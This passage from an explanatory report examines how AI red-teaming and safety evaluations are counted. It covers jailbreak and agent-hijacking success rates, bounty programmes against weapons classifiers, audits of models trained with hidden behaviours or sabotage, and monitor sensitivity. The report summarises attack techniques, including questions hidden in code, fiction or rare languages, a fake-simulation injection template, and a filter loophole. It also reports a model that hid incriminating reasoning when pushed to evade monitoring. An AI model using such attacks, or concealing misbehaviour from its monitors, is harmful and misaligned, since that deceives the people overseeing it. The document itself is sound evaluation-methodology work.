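Even so, for methods that get 50 attempts, 0.83 is a much better baseline than the success rate of a single plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new jailbreak evaluated by Top-1 of K show that it beats repeating the plain request. A harder test is to compare the new jailbreak with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which applies a new random change to the prompt on every attempt.

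### Repeated attempts to hijack an agent

Agents face a related threat called hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website and an agent that reads them may carry them out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes early tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute when it first published them in January 2025. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024.

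CAISI tried to make the agents perform five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or sending a login code to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had carried the same 57% chance of success, more than 98% of attacks would have succeeded within five attempts. Many of the attacks that failed at first must therefore have had very little chance of working.

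The average also hid large differences in severity. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI reports that data theft succeeded less often, but argues that developers should still take it seriously because the consequences would be much worse.

In a separate test, better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the agent's ordinary tasks and tried them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. A Top-1 rate from a fixed list of old attacks can therefore understate what a persistent attacker could do, however large K is.

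Anthropic has since published success rates by number of attempts for several Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for an Opus 4.6 agent that operates a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every goal is equally easy and attempts are independent.

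| Model | 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If all goals were equally easy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Only the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test, so the table does not show steady progress across models. But in every row, the measured rate is below the rate expected if all goals were equally easy, and the gap is largest at 100 and 200 attempts. This pattern would occur if some goals were harder than others.

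On the test used for Opus 5, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5. The ratio could be larger or smaller at 100 attempts.

Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Someone who saw only the coding result might conclude that repeated attempts don't work against this model.

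### Is a conversation one attempt or many?

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages. The early messages may be harmless and only set up the last one, so they are not separate attempts at the goal. Reporting a successful six-message conversation as one success in six attempts would misdescribe the attack.

However, counting a conversation as a single attempt can hide a lot of trial and error. In *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an attack can retry a refused message, go back to an earlier point or start again with a new strategy. The paper defines the success rate as the share of harmful goals for which the model eventually gives a response that the judge accepts. Two attacks can therefore have the same success rate even if one sent far more messages than the other.

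Zhang and colleagues compared five such attacks under a generous and a tight budget. The generous budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model per goal. The tight budget allowed ten exchanges in total, up to three retries per message and no restarts. The success rates below are for two of the attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, and count an attack as successful only if all three judges agreed that it had worked.

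| Target model | Crescendo, up to 50 exchanges | XTeaming, up to 50 exchanges | Crescendo, up to 10 exchanges | XTeaming, up to 10 exchanges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 37.7% | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.8% | 79.3% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8% | 59.5% | 45.9% | 39.0% |

XTeaming outperformed Crescendo on all four models under the generous budget, but Crescendo did better on three of them under the tight one. Crescendo's success rates differed little between the two budgets on most models, which suggests that it made little use of the extra exchanges. XTeaming can restart with a new strategy after a failure, but the tight budget ruled that out.

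The paper also repeats whole conversations. Crescendo used the same broad strategy in each run, with random variation in its wording, while XTeaming used a new strategy each time. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and XTeaming improved more gradually, but they ended at similar levels. K here counts conversations, which may each contain many messages, so a Top-1 of ten from this test is not comparable with one from ten single prompts.

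*MultiBreak* (2026) tested the stronger claim that multi-turn attacks are more effective than single prompts, using single-turn attacks generated for the same harmful goals as its multi-turn conversations. The conversations had a higher success rate when each method got one attempt. But a six-turn conversation sends six user messages in that attempt, while a single-turn attack sends only one.

Suppose a single prompt succeeds 10% of the time and a six-message conversation succeeds 40% of the time. The conversation looks four times as effective per attempt. But if all goals were equally hard and the single-turn attacker could also send six messages, each an independent attempt, it would succeed 46.9% of the time, more often than the conversation. If the goals varied more in difficulty, the conversation could still have the higher success rate.

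*MultiBreak* also examines the harm categories where single-turn attacks had succeeded least often, and finds that six-turn conversations succeeded more often there. Part of that gain could come from choosing the lowest-scoring categories, because a category that scored unusually low by chance will tend to score higher in a new test.

Neither *MultiBreak* nor *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn conversations against repeated single prompts at an equal budget. An evaluator could do this by allowing each method 50 messages per goal, including retries. One attacker could send 50 separate prompts, and the other could hold five conversations of ten messages each. A message limit is fair if the attacker's main constraint is access to the model. If longer conversations require more computation because the model has to reprocess the history, a limit on total text would be fairer.

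### Which attacker the rate describes

Feng and colleagues argue that success after many attempts measures real risk more accurately than one-shot ASR, because attackers can automate their requests and send thousands in parallel. Their argument is most convincing for models with public weights, because an attacker can run such a model privately for as long as the hardware allows, and nobody can cut off their access.

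On a hosted service, every attempt carries some risk of detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is:

p ÷ (p + b − pb)

With p at 1% and no bans, an attacker who never gives up will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, the chance of success drops to 16.8%, and at a 20% risk it drops to 4.8%. A Top-1 of 1,000 would greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who faces such bans. Bans are less effective if the attacker can open new accounts. With five accounts used in turn and a 5% risk of a ban per failure, the chance of success rises to about 60%.

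An attacker can also practise on a similar public model until they find a working prompt, and may then need only one attempt on the hosted model. They can then pass the prompt on to others. For these later users, the relevant figure is that prompt's one-shot success rate, which could be far higher than the average over all the prompts an evaluator tried.

Top-1 of K also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy if the goal is to make an agent send a file, since the attacker can see whether it arrives, but harder if 392 responses all claim to explain a dangerous procedure and only one is correct. In Chouldechova and colleagues' replication, the success rate fell only modestly when a scoring model, rather than the final judge, chose the response. But that scoring model had similar training to the judge, and a real attacker may not have one as good.

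A rate per attempt is more useful for accidental exposure, when a person who isn't searching for a weakness asks an ambiguous question once and receives a harmful answer. The test prompts need to resemble real use, though. Chouldechova and colleagues note that success rates for two types of harm can be meaningfully compared if the prompts follow the distribution of harmful requests that users send. A rate from prompts that researchers made up may mostly reflect how difficult those prompts are.

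Some threats require both rates. Suppose an attacker plants hidden instructions on a website, 1,000 agents visit it, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of obeying. The rate per attempt gives an expected two hijacked agents. The chance that the attacker hijacks at least one is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A company that wants to estimate its customers' losses needs the expected number. If a single hijacked agent could expose a shared password, the chance of at least one hijacking matters more.

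## Counting what a red team finds

To calculate a success rate per attempt or per goal, an evaluator needs a fixed list of goals and a record of every attempt. In most red-team campaigns, participants choose what to attack, abandon ideas that look unpromising and report the ones that seem to work. The evaluator then decides which reports to accept, how serious each is and which describe the same weakness. A finding is a weakness that a red team reports and the evaluator accepts under stated criteria. Different criteria can produce very different numbers of findings from the same campaign.

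### One log, several counts

Suppose 20 people attack a chatbot for a total of 120 hours. They send 2,400 queries in 400 conversations, and each conversation is aimed at one of eight target questions about one kind of weapon. Twelve conversations produce a harmful answer.

| Technique | Successful conversations | Questions answered |
|---|---:|---|
| Hiding the question in computer code | 8 | All eight, once each |
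| Asking for a fictional story | 3 | Question 2 twice, question 5 once |
| Translating the question into a rare language | 1 | Question 5 |

An evaluator who counts every success reports 12 findings. Merging successes that share both a technique and a question leaves 11, and merging by technique alone leaves three distinct weaknesses. Counting only universal jailbreaks, defined here as techniques that work on all eight questions, leaves one.

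How far to merge findings depends on what the count is for. A developer repairing the system needs one entry per repair, so the code trick and the translation make a single entry if decoding every message before classifying it would stop both. Someone estimating what an attacker could learn needs the number of questions answered. The code trick alone gets answers to all eight, so the other two techniques add nothing to that number. A count of three weaknesses also doesn't show their severity, since it gives the translation the same weight as the code trick even though the translation gets only one answer.

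The evaluator also has to choose a denominator.

| What counts | Number | Per thousand queries | Per 100 conversations | Per 100 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful conversations | 12 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Distinct weaknesses | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

If five of the 20 participants produced all the successes, the campaign also had a 25% success rate per participant. Queries, hours and participants measure different kinds of effort. A red teamer with an automated tool can send thousands of queries an hour, which may lower the rate per query and raise the rate per hour.

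### Acceptance and duplicates in public competitions

At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, members of the public attempted 21 challenges to make eight language models fail, from revealing a hidden credit card number to getting a sum wrong. Participants submitted a conversation for grading once they believed they had completed a challenge. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted.

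The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. The figures would match if the rate excluded about 430 submissions that graders had left undecided. ITPro Today reported 2,702 as the number of submissions, but it is the number accepted. The article's success rates for individual challenges, such as 76% for faulty maths and 20% for excusing human rights violations, are shares of submitted attempts. Participants thought these attempts had worked, so the rates partly measure how well people judged their own results.

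The 42.3% also doesn't measure any particular system. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' explanation that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, that others supplied models with additional safety layers, and that the data do not identify which company's model produced which output.

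A more recent competition had a more explicit acceptance rule. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid the attack from the user. In some scenarios the reply had to meet one or two further criteria, and every score had to exceed 7.

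The concealment test excludes many harmful attacks from the count. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also passed the concealment test, so the attack success rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published percentages imply that the agent took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, and the attack success rate was 0.5%. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus with the concealment test and about eight times without it.

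Participants could see how the agent had behaved before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. As at DEF CON, the success rate could therefore be calculated over all attempts or only over those submitted.

| Measure | DEF CON 2023 | Agent competition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted ÷ submissions | 42.3% (2,702 of 6,384) | 12.8% (8,648 of 67,634) |
| Accepted ÷ all conversations or attempts | 15.5% (of 17,469) | 3.2% (of 271,588) |
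| Accepted per participant | 1.2 | 18.6 |

The two events tested different systems on different tasks, so the columns do not show which systems were safer. Within each column, though, changing the denominator from submissions to all attempts cuts the rate by a factor of about three or four.

The figures for the agent competition exclude only exact duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues compared attacks on the same model and scenario by their hashes, short codes calculated from the text. Changing one character produces a different hash, so two almost identical attacks count twice. When they later grouped successful attacks by meaning, they found 63 that used nearly the same template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. One participant had written all 63, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They could count as 63 successes or as one weakness.

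Counting the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded avoids this problem. By that measure, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 35.1% looks much worse for Opus than its 0.5% per attempt, and it can only rise as people make more attempts. The scenario rate is more useful to a company that wants to know which of its agent's tasks an attacker could exploit.

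An automatic rule can also accept attacks that only technically meet it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that judged attacks with a programmatic check, a majority vote of three language models, or both. One challenge was to make an agent reply in French, which its instructions prohibited. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end", a word French shares with English, 100 times, and the judges accepted the result. The competition collected 1.8 million attacks and more than 60,000 successes, according to the abstract. That is too many to check by hand, so the count of successes includes an unknown number of such cases. A later DEF CON challenge instead had a panel of judges evaluate the flaws competitors reported, according to a winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

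### High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Anthropic pays outside red teamers to attack its classifiers and counts only the most serious results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability is high-risk if it produces answers that meet the rubric's half-score threshold on more than five of the eight questions. Only the code trick in the invented log would qualify.

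They compared four systems. Two are the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier, both described earlier. The third is a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and a better one checks only what the first flags. The fourth replaces the cascade's first classifier with a linear probe.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Hours to discovery |
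|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 on average, for four universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100, for one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 on average, for high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30, for the only vulnerability |

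The universal jailbreaks in the table drew answers to all eight questions at the half-detail threshold. But the paper uses the term inconsistently. An early footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The final system's single vulnerability arguably meets that definition, because it drew answers to at least six of the eight.

The hours in the last column are not directly comparable, since some cover only universal jailbreaks and others cover all high-risk vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the longest time to a first vulnerability in any of the four campaigns was 30 hours, so the exchange classifier's other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours, even though its universal jailbreak took 100.

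Successful red teamers also reported these hours themselves, and the figures exclude time spent by those who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one vulnerability. An attacker as skilled as the person who found it might need 30 hours, but a company running another bounty programme should plan for far more hours.

One more vulnerability would have doubled the final system's rate to 0.0101 per thousand queries, dropping it from first place to last among the three newer systems. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the final system improves on the cascade, and the uncertainty interval around such a small count is wide. The evidence that the final system is better than the oldest one is stronger, since the oldest system's rate would have produced 3.7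 on average.

The 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system may stem from fewer underlying weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues trace its failures to two classes of attack, reconstruction and disguised outputs, so merging by class could reduce the count to as few as two.

### How the campaigns differed

The rules changed between the second and third campaigns. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic:

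- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave participants the old questions and their grading rubrics for practice
- stopped charging queries against an allowance of credits
- raised the top reward to $35,000
- paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions

These changes could raise or lower the rate. Practice rubrics make it easier to write an attack that passes. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which increases the denominator without necessarily producing more attacks. Lower pay for partial success could discourage someone from reporting an attack that answers six questions, even though that attack would count as a high-risk vulnerability.

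New questions could matter most. In Anthropic's earlier campaign, Sharma and colleagues counted more than 30 reports with answers to the easiest of their ten questions and only four with answers to the hardest. Replacing half of the questions could easily change how many attacks pass a threshold of six out of eight.

The fairest comparisons are therefore between the first and second systems, and between the third and fourth. Even within these pairs, the protected models differ. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because earlier tests found that classifiers contribute much more to robustness than the model's own safety training. That is reasonable for refusals, but a more capable model might give a more detailed answer to a disguised question, or more easily work out what is being asked.

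The number of queries also depends partly on the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. Suppose a participant sends 1,000 attack prompts. If the classifier blocks 60, all 1,000 prompts enter the denominator, but if a weaker classifier blocks 40, none of the 1,000 do. The stronger classifier therefore gets a larger denominator and a lower vulnerability rate, even if attackers find the same number of vulnerabilities in both. The filter would also drop the queries of a careful attacker who practises elsewhere and is rarely blocked.

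Dividing by queries does not fully correct for the length of a campaign either. If red teamers find the easy weaknesses first, the rate falls as the campaign continues. Three vulnerabilities in the first 100,000 queries give 0.03 per thousand, and another 400,000 queries without success bring it down to 0.006. This effect would give the shorter campaigns higher rates. But an attack that takes 100 hours to develop might never appear in a short campaign.

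The largest omission concerns the cascade. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The five vulnerabilities in the table do not include these, so the figure of 0.0088 per thousand describes what bounty hunters found under the programme's rules and does not measure what a determined expert could do.

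### The earlier bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks, rather than calculating a rate per query, when they tested the first *Constitutional Classifiers* system. They defined a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably obtains detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. The prize was up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten answered, even at half the detail of an unprotected model.

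They also combined each participant's reports, because a real attacker can use several jailbreaks. At the full-detail threshold, this raised the best result only from five questions to six.

The nine reports that answered more than six questions at half detail met a standard close to the later work's standard of six out of eight. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, so the programme produced about 1.9 such reports per thousand hours, compared with 0.6 for the final system in 2026. The comparison is rough because the questions, rules and models all differed, and some of the nine reports may describe the same strategy.

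The effect on ordinary users is easier to compare. The 2025 prototype would have refused about 44% of normal traffic, while the final system flagged 0.05%. Even if the two were equally hard to break, the final system would be a much better product.

The 2025 rules helped attackers by letting them resubmit once, for most of the programme, after learning which answers had passed. But the rules also tied payment to reaching half detail, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a more complete answer. The low scores at full detail are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

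### Weaknesses that nobody found

Red-team reports list the weaknesses the team found. The team's sensitivity is the share of all existing weaknesses that it found, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many exist. A team that finds three weaknesses has found 75% of them if there are four, and 10% if there are 30.

More testing does not necessarily reveal how many weaknesses a model has. In the agent competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Participants may have kept finding new weaknesses, or they may have kept exploiting the same few. Dziemian and colleagues think that some sudden rises came from this kind of reuse.

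Researchers can get a denominator for a red team's detection rate by planting flaws themselves. If they train ten models to misbehave, each in one known way, and the team identifies seven of the behaviours, its sensitivity to planted flaws is 70%. If the team also finds 14 natural flaws in other models, and natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there should be about 20 in total, with six still undiscovered. If natural flaws are harder to find, this estimate is too low.

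For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and was trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model, wrote about 25,000 tokens of its own and submitted ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if a judging model decided that at least one of the ten was right.

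This matching rule is lenient because nine predictions can be wrong without penalty. A human auditor given the list would still have to work out which prediction to believe.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool used a second model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue, and it raised the rate to 58.0%.

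Success rates differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Each behaviour appeared in four models, so each tool had 64 runs per behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the investigator could also read transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri, it found the animal welfare behaviour less often (37 runs) and the deference more often (41 runs). Adding Petri lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, so a team that relied on the average would discard a tool that works well for some flaws.

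The success rate also depends on whether runs are counted separately or pooled by model. With ordinary chat, the investigator found deference in 17 of 64 runs (27%). Each of the four models had only 16 runs, so the successes must come from at least two models. If a model counts as solved when any of its runs identifies the flaw, the investigator solved between 50% and 100% of the models. This pooled figure is relevant only if someone can tell the successful runs from the failures.

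An earlier Anthropic study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), tested pooling directly. An agent investigated a model that had been trained to keep a hidden goal secret, and it uncovered the goal 42% of the time. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, that figure comes from combining the results of several investigations, and the same agent succeeded in only 10% to 13% of single investigations. If the runs were independent, four or five investigations at those rates would include at least one success about 42% of the time.

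How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easily an auditor can find it. With the best tool in *AuditBench*, the investigator identified about 85% of behaviours in models trained on documents describing them. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% for models trained on example conversations. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw more closely resembles one that arises by accident, so neither percentage can be used as an auditor's sensitivity to real flaws.

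*AuditBench* also has no false-positive rate, since every model in the main test had a planted flaw. The test would not penalize an investigator that accused every model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a much smaller test. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag either of the two benign ones. Five models are too few for a useful percentage, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage.

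### Proof of existence

Red teaming needs no rate when it serves the older purpose that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, proving that a failure exists. One working attack disproves the claim that a system cannot produce a certain harm, and a developer can start repairing the weakness without knowing how many queries it took to find. Anyone can also lower a rate per query by adding thousands of useless queries.

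When counting red-team findings, the evaluator should check that each attack works again. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models, and many failed the second time. Even so, attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half of the time. An attack that works half the time still exposes a serious weakness, because the attacker can repeat it.

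The main result of CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is that at least one attack succeeded against every model tested. That is reason enough for a company not to give any of these agents unrestricted access to sensitive files. It doesn't help the company choose between them, because a model that participants broke in 13 scenarios counts the same as one they broke in all 37.

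A failed search proves much less than a successful one, as the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside Anthropic's bounty programme show.

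## Measuring detection in live traffic

A company that runs a classifier has a record of everything it flagged, but nobody has labelled the harmful outputs it let through. The company can easily publish its flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. That rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

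Prevalence is the share of units that are harmful. From live traffic alone, the company knows only the flag rate, which is the share of units the classifier flags. A low flag rate may mean that the classifier raises few false alarms, that it misses most of the harm, or that users rarely ask for anything harmful.

A test set can't fill this gap, because its harmful examples are ones that somebody has already found or written. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's misuse monitor on synthetic examples, borderline cases from live traffic, and conversations that its investigators had picked out. Sensitivity on these examples measures how well the monitor detects known kinds of misuse, but not how well it detects misuse that nobody has noticed.

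### A month of flags without labels

Developers can test a classifier in a shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic but its decisions do not affect users. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system's linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

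The paper gives no harm labels for this traffic, and very different classifiers could have produced the same 500 flags:

| Harmful queries per million | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

The flag rate does set an upper limit on false alarms, because even if every flag was wrong, the system would have refused only one harmless query in 2,000. The 5.5% also helps estimate compute use, since the more compute-intensive classifier ran on about one query in 18.

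Cunningham and colleagues say that their system has a lower false-positive rate than an earlier system, which flagged 0.38% of queries. They measured flags rather than false positives, but the claim is probably right. The earlier system could have had a lower false-positive rate only if more than 0.33% of all queries, about one in 300, were correctly flagged requests about weapons.

The same argument does not work for smaller differences in refusal rate. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production queries and the two-stage cascade 0.036%, both less than the final system's 0.050%. A system that catches more attacks will also flag more queries, so a lower rate is not necessarily better, although the paper's comparison table marks it that way.

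Flag rates also depend on the traffic. The exchange classifier and the older pair of classifiers had the same 0.1% refusal rate on a public sample of chatbot conversations, but on production traffic the older pair refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's rate.

Running two models on the same tasks removes differences in traffic, but the classifier may still catch a different share of each model's misbehaviour. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, mainly in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the classifier's lower sensitivity to Astra's misbehaviour.

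### Reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers have to read some of the outputs that the classifier did not flag. Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs and the classifier flags 500. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 400 are harmful. They also read a random sample of 10,000 of the 999,500 unflagged outputs and find two harmful ones.

Each output in that sample represents about 100 unflagged outputs, so the two harmful ones imply about 200 misses. The estimated sensitivity is 400 ÷ (400 + 200), or about 67%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 400 ÷ 402, or 99.5%, which is far too high.

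If the reviewers had time to check only 100 of the flagged outputs and found 80 harmful, each of those 80 would represent five harmful outputs, which again gives an estimate of 400.

The result depends heavily on a few outputs:

| Harmful outputs in the unflagged sample | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 200 | 67% |
| 3 | 300 | 57% |
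| 4 | 400 | 50% |

If there were 200 misses, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 14% of the time, so finding none would not establish that the classifier catches everything. A sample ten times as large would contain about 20 misses, and one more or fewer would change the estimate by only about a percentage point.

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on outputs the classifier nearly flagged. Suppose 20,000 unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 misses. Reading 5,000 of them should turn up about 37 misses, enough for a fairly stable estimate for that group. In Anthropic's system, the queries the probe escalated and the second stage cleared would be a natural group to sample this way.

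The reviewers still need to sample the remaining 979,500 outputs. If they read another 5,000 from this group, they have only about a one in four chance of finding any of its 50 misses, and finding just one would add 196 to the estimated number of misses. The classifier gave these misses low scores, perhaps because the attacker used a disguise that wasn't in its training data.

Labelling errors are a serious problem when harm is this rare. If a model reviews the outputs and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, it will add about ten false cases to the two real ones. The estimated number of misses then rises to 1,200, and sensitivity falls from 67% to 25%. People can correct this with little effort by rereading the 12 outputs that the model labelled harmful, but they won't find the harmful outputs that it labelled harmless.

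Once the classifier stops a response, reviewers can't see whether the finished answer would have been harmful. A shadow deployment avoids this problem because the model completes its answer.

Attackers also retry after a block. An attacker who gets the answer on the tenth attempt adds nine catches and one miss to the log, which makes sensitivity look high.

### Abuse in public chat logs

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, applied part of this procedure to a public dataset of 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, from April to August 2023. They studied users' hostility towards chatbots, along with jailbreak attempts and requests for toxic content, so the harmful unit is a user message rather than a model output. Most of the conversations come from a website where people compare chatbots, which attracts unusually many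 users who want to test a model's limits.

Two detectors checked the messages. One searches for word patterns such as insults, threats and commands to ignore previous instructions. The other is OpenAI's moderation tool, whose decisions the dataset includes for every message. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations.

The rates are close partly because the conversations are short, averaging 1.9 user messages. If no conversation had contained more than one flagged message, 9.6% of conversations would have had a flag. The actual figure is lower because flagged conversations contain an average of about 1.4 flagged messages.

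Many of the flags were wrong. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label samples of flagged messages, then checked some of its labels by hand. For the adjusted estimate, they used the moderation tool's flags only for harassment and hate. The numbers below follow from their published counts and percentages.

| Flagged by | Messages | Genuine, judging by the sample | Estimated genuine messages |
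|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation tool only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | about 30% | 13,500 |

The correction reduces the rate from 3.00% of user messages to 0.90%. Most of the moderation tool's additional flags were on requests for toxic text about other people, which do not count as mistreating the assistant.

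The 0.90% excludes everything the detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment (13.8%). If that share held across all 1.4 million unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed nearly 200,000 cases and caught less than a tenth of the total. But the 29 messages were the first in a list and came from one part of the dataset, so they were not a random sample. They are good evidence that the detectors miss many cases, but too weak to estimate sensitivity.

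Repeated messages also complicate the count. About 37% of flagged messages exactly duplicate an earlier one, and the 6,403 flags for jailbreak commands cover only 2,199 different texts. A detector that misses one popular template could lose hundreds of detections.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the share of conversations flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Much of the difference was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. A company whose product attracts more hostile users will therefore have a higher flag rate than another company using the same classifier.

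### Prevalence per message and per user

The public logs contain no user identifiers, so Zeng and colleagues could not calculate a rate per person. OpenAI can do so for ChatGPT, and its October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates what share of messages and of weekly users show signs of a mental-health crisis or emotional dependence.

| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
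|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

The user figures are higher because one relevant message is enough to count a person, while all of that person's ordinary messages still count toward the message total. Suppose 10,000 people each send 50 messages in a week, and 15 of them each send ten that suggest emotional dependence. Then 0.15% of users are affected, but only 150 of 500,000 messages, or 0.03%.

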